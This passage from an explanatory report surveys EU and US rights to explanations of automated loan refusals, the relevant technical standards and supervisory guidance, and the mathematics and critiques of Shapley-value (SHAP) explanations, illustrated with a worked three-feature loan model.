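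Wendehorst and Dorffner write that the European Parliament added this right in 2023. The Commission's original draft contained no similar right. They describe the right as the only individual right, in the strict sense, that the Act gives affected people.

Article 86 of the AI Act is wider than the GDPR right in one respect. If a loan officer reviews every refusal and has real authority to change it, the decision is arguably no longer "solely" automated, and Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. Article 86 requires only that the deployer based the decision on the system's output or, according to recital 171, mainly on that output. Wendehorst and Dorffner read this as covering, in principle, any use of the system that by its nature could substantially influence the result. They also argue that a deployer can't escape the obligation by claiming to have used a high-risk system only for a minor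 task.

However, Article 86 may require a less detailed explanation. The "main elements of the decision" could mean the facts and rules on which the lender relied, which would be closer to Górski's idea of a justification than to an account of the model. Article 86 doesn't include the phrase "procedure and principles actually applied". It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent right, so the GDPR would still mostly govern a fully automated loan refusal.

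The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs, and recital 12 excludes systems that use only rules defined by people. The lender's three-feature model therefore probably falls outside the Act if a manager wrote its rule by hand, while a neural network that learned the same eight outputs from past decisions would fall inside it. The GDPR does not make this distinction.

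### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, EU legislators amended Article 113, which sets the dates, by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reasons given in the recitals are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Articles 13 and 14 are in Chapter III, Section 2, so neither binds the lender yet.

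The amendment didn't postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* also gives. But the right depends on a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III.

The European Commission addressed this point before the amendment became law, in *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national officials. It said that provisions such as Article 86 "may already apply" but have no practical effect, because no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. The slides discussed a draft with a more flexible timetable, which Parliament and the Council later replaced with fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). That change doesn't affect the Commission's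 argument, because the final text also suspends nearly all of Article 6.

An applicant could argue that Article 86 applies before 2 December 2027, because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III", the list already exists, and the legislators could have postponed the right but chose not to. But the heading of Annex III refers back to Article 6, so the Commission's reading looks stronger, though its slides don't bind a court and the Court of Justice hasn't ruled. A refused applicant therefore can't be sure of relying on Article 86 before that date.

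She may have to wait much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers all copies of the same type and model. A lender could buy a scoring system in 2029 and still be exempt if the vendor lawfully sold the first copy before December 2027 and hadn't significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline.

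As worded, the exemption applies to Article 86, because "operators" includes deployers. But the recital on the exemption is mostly about sparing providers new requirements and certification, so a court might read the exemption more narrowly. Lenders also retrain their models regularly, and it is debatable whether retraining on newer data changes a system's design.

### A newer right for borrowers

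European borrowers may get more from *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive. Member states had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can obtain "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

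The right arises whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. A lender can't avoid it by having an officer approve each refusal. The right also doesn't depend on whether the software counts as AI, so even a hand-written rule with three features would qualify. The directive presents the explanation as part of human intervention, so the applicant should be able to put her questions to a person.

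The directive doesn't cover mortgages or business loans, so Article 86 of the AI Act could eventually matter more for home buyers. A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve. If a country is late in passing its law, a consumer there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private lender.

Article 18(8) is less clear than the GDPR about how accurate the explanation must be. It has no wording like "actually applied", although a false explanation would hardly be an explanation of the assessment. Both laws apply to fully automated refusals, and courts will probably read them together.

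### Specific reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has prohibited discrimination in lending and entitled refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally requires a lender to notify a refused applicant within 30 days of receiving her complete application. The notice must include the principal reasons for the refusal or state her right to request them. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

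The duty applies whether a person, a simple scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so the European arguments about what counts as solely automated don't arise. It also requires less explanation than European law. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if the lender doesn't add that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

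The commentary sets out the arithmetic in more detail than any of the European rules. It describes two ways for a lender with a points system to choose its reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed, or with the average for all applicants, and then give as reasons the factors on which she falls furthest short. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

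The loan model can be written as a points system that gives the same eight decisions: two points for steady income, one for a clean record, one for a guarantor, and a pass mark of three. Applicants who just pass have steady income and exactly one of the other two features. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, those who just pass average 2 points for income and 0.5 for each of the other features. The table shows how far two refused applicants fall short of these averages, with a minus sign where they exceed them.

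| Refused applicant | Compared with | Income | Record | Guarantor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady income only | People who just passed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steady income only | All applicants | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean record only | People who just passed | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean record only | All applicants | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

For the applicant with steady income, both methods correctly identify the credit record and the guarantor. But she couldn't tell from a notice listing "credit record" and "no guarantor" that fixing either one is enough.

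The applicant who has only a clean record fares worse. Both methods rightly put income first. But if the lender lists every factor with a shortfall, the list will also include her lack of a guarantor, which made no difference to the decision. With steady income she wouldn't need a guarantor, and without it a guarantor wouldn't help. She could spend months persuading a relative to guarantee the loan and be refused again. The methods measure distance from an average rather than what the decision depended on.

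The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in guidance from 2022 and 2023. It said that a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons on the grounds that its own technology is opaque, and can't tick the nearest item on the sample form if that isn't the real reason. In the 2022 guidance, the Bureau also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. This warning is close to Rudin's complaint about explanation models, and it would be a problem for a lender that uses LIME without measuring its errors.

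An agency can drop guidance more easily than regulations, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself. In November 2025 the bureau proposed to cut back other parts of Regulation B, including liability for neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group, but it did not propose changing the section on refusal notices. These notices can't replace tests for group effects, because the reasons given to one applicant don't show how the model treats everyone else.

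A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender refuses someone because of a credit bureau's report. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. This may be more useful than any explanation of the model to an applicant whose file contains somebody else's default. If the lender used a credit score, it must also tell her up to four key factors that lowered the score, in order of their effect. (It may list an additional factor if the number of recent credit enquiries was a key factor.) The factors are easy to rank when the score is a sum of points. When a model's features interact, several ways of measuring a feature's effect are defensible, and they can produce different rankings.

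### How accurate must the explanation be?

None of these rules prescribes a mathematical method of explanation. Recital 71 of the GDPR calls for "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling, not for explanation. The commentary on Regulation B describes two calculations but expressly accepts others.

The rules require explanations to be faithful to the model. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and the American commentary requires the factors actually considered or scored. Neither specifies how to measure faithfulness or how much error is acceptable, so a lender can't tell from them whether an explanation that agrees with its model 95% of the time would be enough.

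They also don't require a stated reason to be sufficient for the outcome. In Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's story, Clive and his friend Bessie received opposite decisions for the same stated reasons. Both statements could be lawful under Regulation B if age and income really were the principal factors. In Europe, Clive could argue that the stated reasons don't help him contest his refusal because they fit an approval equally well. That is a plausible reading of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but the Court hasn't adopted it.

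| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it must contain | How accurate it must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person subject to a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles applied to her data, and which data the controller used | It must describe what the controller actually applied; no numerical standard |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 for credit scoring) | The deployer | Instructions for interpreting and using the output, with the system's accuracy | Complete and correct information; no measure of faithfulness |
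| AI Act, Article 14 (same date) | The person overseeing the system | The means to understand, question and override outputs | Enough for correct interpretation; no measure |
| AI Act, Article 86 (probably no practical effect before the same date) | The person affected by the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful"; no separate accuracy standard |
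| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The consumer | The creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of automated processing | "Clear and comprehensible"; no separate accuracy standard |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The refused applicant | The specific principal reasons | They must accurately describe factors actually considered or scored; no numerical standard |
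| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The person refused because of a credit score | Usually up to four key factors that lowered the score | The order must follow their effect on the score; no prescribed way to measure it |

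## What do technical standards and sector supervisors ask for?

Legislators often leave technical detail to standards bodies and supervisors, so a lender that wants to know how accurate its explanations must be would look at their documents next. These vary a lot in how legally binding they are.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | What happens if a company ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principle | Governments, usually through an international body | Nothing directly |
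| Voluntary standard or technical report | A body such as ISO, IEEE or NIST | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to it |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | The company has to show in some other way that it complies with the law |
| Supervisory guidance | The authority that oversees a sector | It depends on the supervisor, which may criticise the company or order changes |

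The OECD's AI Principles call for easy-to-understand information that lets affected people see how a system reached an outcome. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics also calls for explainability. Researchers often cite both as motivation, but neither includes a test of whether an explanation is accurate.

Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, cite a review of more than 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines, 87% of which mention transparency. They complain that such documents tell technologists to make systems transparent without explaining how.

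### Accuracy as a principle

The clearest demand for accurate explanations is in a voluntary report from NIST called *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312, 2021). The principles are:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
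- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST separates explanation accuracy, which researchers usually call faithfulness, from decision accuracy, and a system can have either one without the other. In the credit bureau example, the refusal was a mistake but the explanation was accurate. If the default had really been the applicant's, the refusal would have followed the lender's policy, but LIME could still have given an inaccurate explanation of it.

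NIST didn't quantify the principle. In 2021, decision accuracy had established metrics, but researchers were still developing metrics for explanations. NIST also accepted that its principles can conflict. A detailed explanation may be accurate but hard to follow, and a shorter, easier one may omit most of what the system did.

The knowledge-limits principle covers a problem that a faithful explanation can't fix. In one of NIST's examples, a bird classifier receives a picture of an apple and should report that it can't find a bird. The loan model can't give a warning like this. Someone who has just moved to the country has no credit record, clean or otherwise, but the model accepts only yes or no. If the lender enters "no", the model treats her exactly like someone who has defaulted. The explanation would be faithful to the model but wouldn't tell her that the model had no way to represent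 her case.

### Catalogues and levels

ISO/IEC TS 6254, the 2025 specification that adopted "explainability" as its umbrella term, is closer to a catalogue of methods than a set of requirements. ISO (2025) says it describes approaches and methods that "can be used" to meet people's explainability objectives, and ISO's drafting rules use "can" for possibilities and "shall" for requirements.

In a late draft of its specification, ISO sorted explanation methods by properties such as completeness, depth and the audience's expertise. The draft also included a subsection on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations, and an annex on dangers such as over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. This could help a lender choose a method, but the specification doesn't set a minimum accuracy for the resulting explanation.

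IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from level 0 (none) to level 5, with separate grades for groups such as users, the public and accident investigators. For users, level 1 roughly amounts to providing a good manual. Level 3 requires a function that explains what the system has just done, and level 4 requires one that explains what the system would do in a hypothetical situation.

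A lender might reach level 3 by giving its loan officers a button that returns a reason for each refusal, and level 4 by letting them ask what would happen if the applicant found a guarantor. The levels depend on which functions exist, so the button could qualify for level 3 as easily with a LIME chart as with a proof. The standard's definition of transparency does require the information to be honest, but a higher level doesn't mean a more accurate explanation.

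### A standard that uses proofs

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is explicitly mathematical. It sets out how to choose and apply formal methods, which are techniques for proving statements about a system, to assess the robustness of neural networks. One such property is stability. For a classifier f, an input x and a distance ε, a proof of stability establishes that

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within distance ε of x

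Testing a thousand altered inputs can't establish this, because the next one might get a different output.

For the loan model, let ε allow one feature to change. Of the eight possible applicants, only the one with no steady income, no clean record and no guarantor gets the same output after any such change. The other seven are each one change away from the opposite decision. A lender wants its model to respond when somebody gets a steady income, so this sensitivity isn't a fault. Stability is more useful where small changes shouldn't matter, such as slight noise in a photograph.

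A stability proof doesn't explain why the applicant was refused, and the standard doesn't cover explanations, so it sets no requirement for their accuracy. But the standard is evidence that standards bodies will accept proof as a method once a property has an exact definition.

### Harmonised standards and the AI Act

A harmonised standard has more legal weight than any of these. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn legal requirements into technical specifications, and experts from industry, academia and civil society write the drafts. If the Commission decides that a finished standard reflects the law, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to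 public authorities, which have to show that the system does not comply.

This gives the drafters considerable influence, because Article 13 of the AI Act doesn't define how much transparency deployers need. If a cited standard accepted a ranked list of features, a vendor that supplied one would be presumed to comply, and an authority that thought the list misleading would have to prove it. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about its role in reviewing the AI standards and about how transparent and inclusive the drafting is.

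The first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal was EN 18286:2026, which took effect on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as covering how organisations that provide AI systems set up and maintain a quality management system. A vendor with excellent procedures can still supply explanations that don't match its model, and following EN 18286 doesn't create a presumption that its system meets the Act's requirements on transparency or human oversight.

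The standards on those two subjects are still drafts. CEN and CENELEC originally planned to combine them with logging in a single document, as a project notice from ISS, the Serbian standards institute, records. They have since split the work into three parts:

- Part 1 now covers only logging. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went to national members for comment in May.
- Part 2 covers transparency. The summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, for organisations in any sector.
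- Part 3 covers human oversight. The German standards body published it as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

The contents list DIN published for Part 3 includes ways for a person to disregard, override or reverse an output. It also lists a clause on testing for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Interpretation of outputs, including interpretation tools, takes up about one page. No heading mentions testing these tools for accuracy, although a false explanation can mislead a loan officer as much as a false score can.

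The European Commission's instructions may be part of the reason. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) orders a separate standard on accuracy, but defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, which doesn't include the accuracy of its explanations. The request also calls, where applicable, for "objectively verifiable criteria" and testing methods, so the drafters of Part 2 could include a test of faithfulness.

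They would have to show that the test is mature enough because, under the same request, standards must reflect the state of the art. The Commission defines this as accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. Checking explanations of a small decision tree would probably qualify, but proofs about very large neural networks might not.

The Commission didn't request specifications for the applicant's own right to an explanation, in Article 86, although the drafters must take into account the chapter that contains it. She would also have to pay to read most of these documents. DIN sells the draft on human oversight from €105.20, and ISO charges 204 Swiss francs for TS 6254. In 2024 the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

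### What bank supervisors have noticed

Financial supervisors have checked banks' models for decades. In September 2025 the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how supervisors should deal with models that nobody can fully explain. It reviewed guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. The rest implied it, for instance through the expectation that a bank's directors understand its models well enough to challenge them.

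The paper lists five limits of current explanation methods:

- An explanation may not represent the model's actual decision.
- A small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a broader population.
- There is no universally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

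The missing metric causes supervisors the most difficulty, because they cannot set a maximum error without one. The problem is smaller for explanations that make a precise claim. For example, anyone can check all eight possible applicants to confirm that the loan model refuses everyone who has neither a clean record nor a guarantor. But there is no agreed way to measure how much each feature "contributed".

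Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat explainability as a matter of degree and suggest that supervisors require more of it for riskier uses. They note the irony that existing rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, because a model that is hard to explain and has an important use gets a high-risk rating.

They propose a limited waiver that would let a bank use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, closer human oversight, and circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. If the bank used the model to calculate its required capital, the supervisor could restrict the model to certain exposures or set a stricter minimum for the result.

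These safeguards make sense for protecting a bank from its model, but they do less for a refused applicant because they test the model's outputs and not its explanations. A model can be consistent while the lender's explanation tool gives the applicant the wrong reason for the refusal.

The waiver also assumes that complex models sometimes perform much better, which is disputed. Bell and colleagues cite growing evidence that transparent systems lose little or no accuracy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest making developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler challenger models, which would at least show whether it performs better on the bank's own loans.

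In July 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested that insurers might deploy complex AI only alongside tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits. Using these tools doesn't guarantee very accurate explanations, because a firm could truthfully report using LIME whatever kernel width it chose.

### The United States and Canada

American bank supervisors have recently moved away from an explicit explainability test. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used to have a handbook booklet that called for a judgement on whether a model's level of explainability suited its use when the model's design was hard to evaluate. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the booklet on 17 April, along with 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

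The OCC and two other agencies jointly issued the replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It also replaced SR 11-7, the main American guidance on model risk since 2011. Validators are supposed to assess whether a model's design is sound. For some models, according to the guidance, "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the theory behind the design. A bank may therefore use interpretability measures but doesn't have to, and the passage doesn't address how accurate they are.

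None of the document is enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies describe both as novel and rapidly evolving, and leave banks to choose suitable controls. When it announced the guidance, the OCC said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

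The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A hand-written version of the loan rule would therefore probably fall outside both the guidance and the AI Act. Neither exclusion affects a bank's duties under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Canada is moving the other way. *Guideline E-23*, from the federal financial supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated banks and insurers, in proportion to their size and risk. Institutions should set explainability requirements when they develop a model, and these may vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and potential effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers then evaluate whether the outputs are "appropriately explainable". OSFI added explainability guidance throughout the final version because firms had asked for more.

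The guideline lets each institution decide what "appropriately" means. One bank could require its explanations to match the model in 99% of cases, and another could require only that each refusal come with a chart. OSFI would have to judge both without a common measure. Still, the Canadian approach puts a named person in a position to ask whether the explanations are true, and the American guidance does not.

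Third-party models make that question harder to answer. In a 2024 survey by the UK authorities, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a third-party model that a firm doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose. SR 26-2 is more permissive, acknowledging that vendors may withhold code and data. It recommends that banks learn what they can about the design and keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes.

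### Medical devices

Regulators of medical devices depend more on testing than on explanation. In joint guiding principles from 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator asked manufacturers to communicate a machine-learning device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. If no one can explain a device's logic, its manufacturer can still follow the principles by reporting how well the device performs and where it fails. The principles set no requirement for how accurate an explanation must be.

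In American law, explanation helps determine which software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is exempt if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they needn't rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. The exemption makes sense if a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. An inaccurate explanation would defeat the purpose of this review, since the doctor would be reviewing reasons the software never used. But the statute doesn't specify how closely the stated basis must match the computation.

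## What do Shapley values guarantee?

There is no agreed measure of how much each feature contributed to a decision, but the most popular candidate is the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to answer a question in game theory: how should people divide what they earned together if some contributed more than others? Explainability researchers treat the features as the people and the model's output as the earnings.

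### The formula and the axioms

Let N be the set of players and n their number. A game gives every group S of players a number v(S), the amount that group could earn without the others. The Shapley value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the difference i makes by joining S. To see where the first comes from, imagine that the players enter a room one at a time and each gets credit for the change in v on entering. The Shapley value is a player's average credit over all possible orders of entry, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S enter before i.

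Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole amount, so Σ φ(i) = v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty group.
- Symmetry: if i and j make the same difference to every group that contains neither, then φ(i) = φ(j).
- Null player: if i makes no difference to any group, then φ(i) = 0.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, v + w, then each player's score in it is the sum of that player's scores in v and w.

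Uniqueness appeals to anyone who has to defend an explanation. A lender using LIME must choose a kernel width, and an applicant's lawyer can ask why it didn't choose another. If the lender uses Shapley values instead, it can answer that any other way of dividing the total breaks at least one of four published axioms. For example, the Banzhaf index, from the study of voting, satisfies the other three axioms but not efficiency, so its scores may not add up to the total.

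The first three axioms are easy to defend as principles of fairness. Additivity is more of a mathematical convenience, though it lets a lender that adds the outputs of two models add the scores too. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) emphasises that the theorem also takes the game as given. A different v produces different Shapley values, and the axioms don't help anyone choose v.

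### The loan refusal in SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the method that made Shapley values popular in AI. More than 34,000 papers had cited theirs by May 2025. Its game is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X agrees with the applicant on the features in S ]

This is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary.

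Take the refused applicant with steady income, no clean record and no guarantor. Suppose the three features are independent and each is "yes" for half of all applicants. The averages are:

| Features fixed at her values | Average output |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3/8 |
| Income | 3/4 |
| Record | 1/4 |
| Guarantor | 1/4 |
| Income and record | 1/2 |
| Income and guarantor | 1/2 |
| Record and guarantor | 0 |
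| All three | 0 |

Now fix the features one at a time. If income comes first, the average rises from 3/8 to 3/4, so income gets +3/8. Fixing the record next lowers the average to 1/2, and the guarantor takes it to 0. The same calculation for all six orders gives:

| Order | Income | Record | Guarantor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, record, guarantor | +3/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Income, guarantor, record | +3/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
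| Record, income, guarantor | +1/4 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| Guarantor, income, record | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| Record, guarantor, income | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| Guarantor, record, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| Average | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |

The scores add up to −9/24, or −3/8, which is the gap between the average output and hers. The missing record and the missing guarantor get equal scores, as symmetry requires.

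### Filling in the absent features

A model needs a value for every feature, so somebody has to decide what values the absent features take. The calculation above used a population in which the eight kinds of applicant are equally common. If 90% of applicants had steady income, hers would be less unusual, so its score would fall from 5/24 to 1/24. The scores of the other two features would become about −0.36 each.

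The lender could instead compare her with one reference applicant. Her scores are 0, −1/2 and −1/2 against an applicant who has all three features. They are all 0 against an applicant who has none, because the model refuses both her and that applicant, so there is no gap to divide. Averaging over the three kinds of approved applicant again gives 0, −1/2 and −1/2. All of these scores are Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms.

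When features are correlated, the lender must also choose whether the averages respect the correlation. Suppose its files also record whether each applicant has a partner. The model never reads this entry, but in the lender's data the people with a partner are exactly those with a guarantor. If the averages respect this pattern, learning that she has no partner is as informative as learning that she has no guarantor. The two features then make the same difference to every group, so by symmetry they have the same score, −11/96. If the lender fills in absent features without regard to the pattern, the partner entry scores 0, but some of the averages then include people with a partner and no guarantor, and the data contain no such people.

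The null-player axiom guarantees a zero score only for a feature that doesn't affect the game. A feature the model ignores can still affect the game through correlation alone, so its score may not be zero. This matters if the feature is race or sex, since a non-zero score could look like evidence that the model used it.

### Is a score for steady income a mistake?

The applicant's steady income scores +5/24, although the other two features are enough to guarantee the refusal. Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argue that such cases refute SHAP. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the outcome. The only such set here is the record and the guarantor, so income is irrelevant in their sense, and they hold that it should score zero.

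Such mismatches are very common in small models. In *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same answer. An irrelevant feature could get a non-zero score in more than 99% of these functions, and the largest score in 1.9%.

Their most striking example is a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities its students will take up. The model predicts one for every honours student. Among the others, it predicts seven for arts students from urban households, four for other arts students and none for everyone else. For an honours student who studies science and comes from an urban household, the prediction of one depends only on her being an honours student. Yet the exact SHAP scores are:

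- honours student: 0
- urban household: +1/12
- science: −1/2

Her honours status scores zero because its effects cancel exactly over the six orders in which her features can be learned. Learning it first lowers the average prediction from 17/12 to 1, while learning it when we know only that she studies science raises the average from 1/2 to 1. If the model predicted three and two activities for the arts students instead of seven and four, honours would become her highest-scoring feature, at about 0.28, even though the predictions for honours students would not change.

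No yes-or-no model with four features showed such a complete reversal, in which every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. But in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that for any number of features from four upwards, some yes-or-no model gives its largest score to an irrelevant feature.

Their construction can be turned into a loan model in which the lender requires steady income and exactly one of three kinds of security. For an applicant with steady income and no security, the Shapley values are about +0.17 for income and −0.12 for each missing security, although she would have been rejected whatever her income. The proof shows that such models exist at every size, but not how often training produces them. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in models with continuous outputs that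 change gradually with the input, so the problem isn't confined to yes-or-no decisions.

### The reply from the average

A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores measure how far each feature pushed the output away from an average, and were never meant to identify what was sufficient. Steady income does raise an applicant's prospects, from 3/8 to 3/4 if nothing else is known, and +5/24 averages its effect over the different orders in which features can be added. The nonzero score breaks no axiom, because the null-player rule requires a zero only for a feature that never changes the average.

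*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), another paper in the same series, responds to the objection that the two approaches might simply measure different things. It argues that a measure of importance shouldn't give zero to a feature of "paramount importance" and its largest score to one that serves no purpose in an explanation. The critics also cite a promise made by two advocates, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who used Shapley values to explain predictions in 2010 and wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

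The reply successfully defends the mathematics, because the critics' examples don't contradict Shapley's theorem. A lender may also have good reasons to want to know how features push a prediction away from an average. But the critics are right about how people will read the scores. "No influence on the prediction" can mean that a feature never moves any of the averages, or that this output would have been the same whatever the feature's value. The axiom covers only the first meaning, and a refused applicant will probably assume the second. The student example is worse for SHAP, because honours status moves the averages a lot and still scores zero.

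### Corrected scores

The critics don't want to abandon Shapley's formula. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep it and change the game:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise

A feature's score is then the share of orders in which adding it completes a guarantee. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik measured voting power the same way in 1954, by counting how often a voter's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. For the refused applicant, the guarantee is complete once both the record and the guarantor have been added. Each is added after the other in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2, and income scores 0. In the college example, honours scores 1 and the other features score 0.

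Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this game a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Unlike ordinary SHAP scores, these scores also don't depend on how anyone codes the outputs as numbers. If a lender's model can refuse, refer to a manager or approve, coding these outcomes as 0, 1 and 10 instead of 0, 1 and 2 could change which feature ranks first under SHAP.

The corrected scores are never negative, so they can't show that steady income counted in her favour. If only the complete set of n features guarantees the output, every feature gets 1/n, so the scores don't rank the features.

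Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder change, which keeps the averages but replaces the model's output with 1 when it matches the class the applicant received, and 0 otherwise. They ran both versions on every possible input to six small decision trees. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 4 to 15 of each tree's 16 or 24 inputs, and the modified version never did. The change wouldn't help in the loan case, because the lender's model already has only two outputs and the change would just reverse the signs.

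### The cost of exact scores

With n features there are 2ⁿ groups to consider, and each group needs its own average. The loan model has eight groups, and each added feature doubles the number. Efficient exact methods exist for some kinds of model, including decision trees with yes-or-no features. For general logical formulas, computing the scores is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult logical puzzle, and nobody knows a fast method. Computing the corrected scores is NP-hard even for certain logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores a computer can find quickly.

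Most users therefore rely on estimates, which may not satisfy the axioms. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP software's estimates with exact Shapley values on models simple enough for exact calculation. SHAP's values essentially never matched the exact ones, and it almost never ranked the features in the same order.

An estimate can have a guarantee of its own. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, use a method that draws orders at random and averages the credits. The user chooses an error ε and a risk α, and the method draws enough orders that

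P( |estimate − exact score| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α

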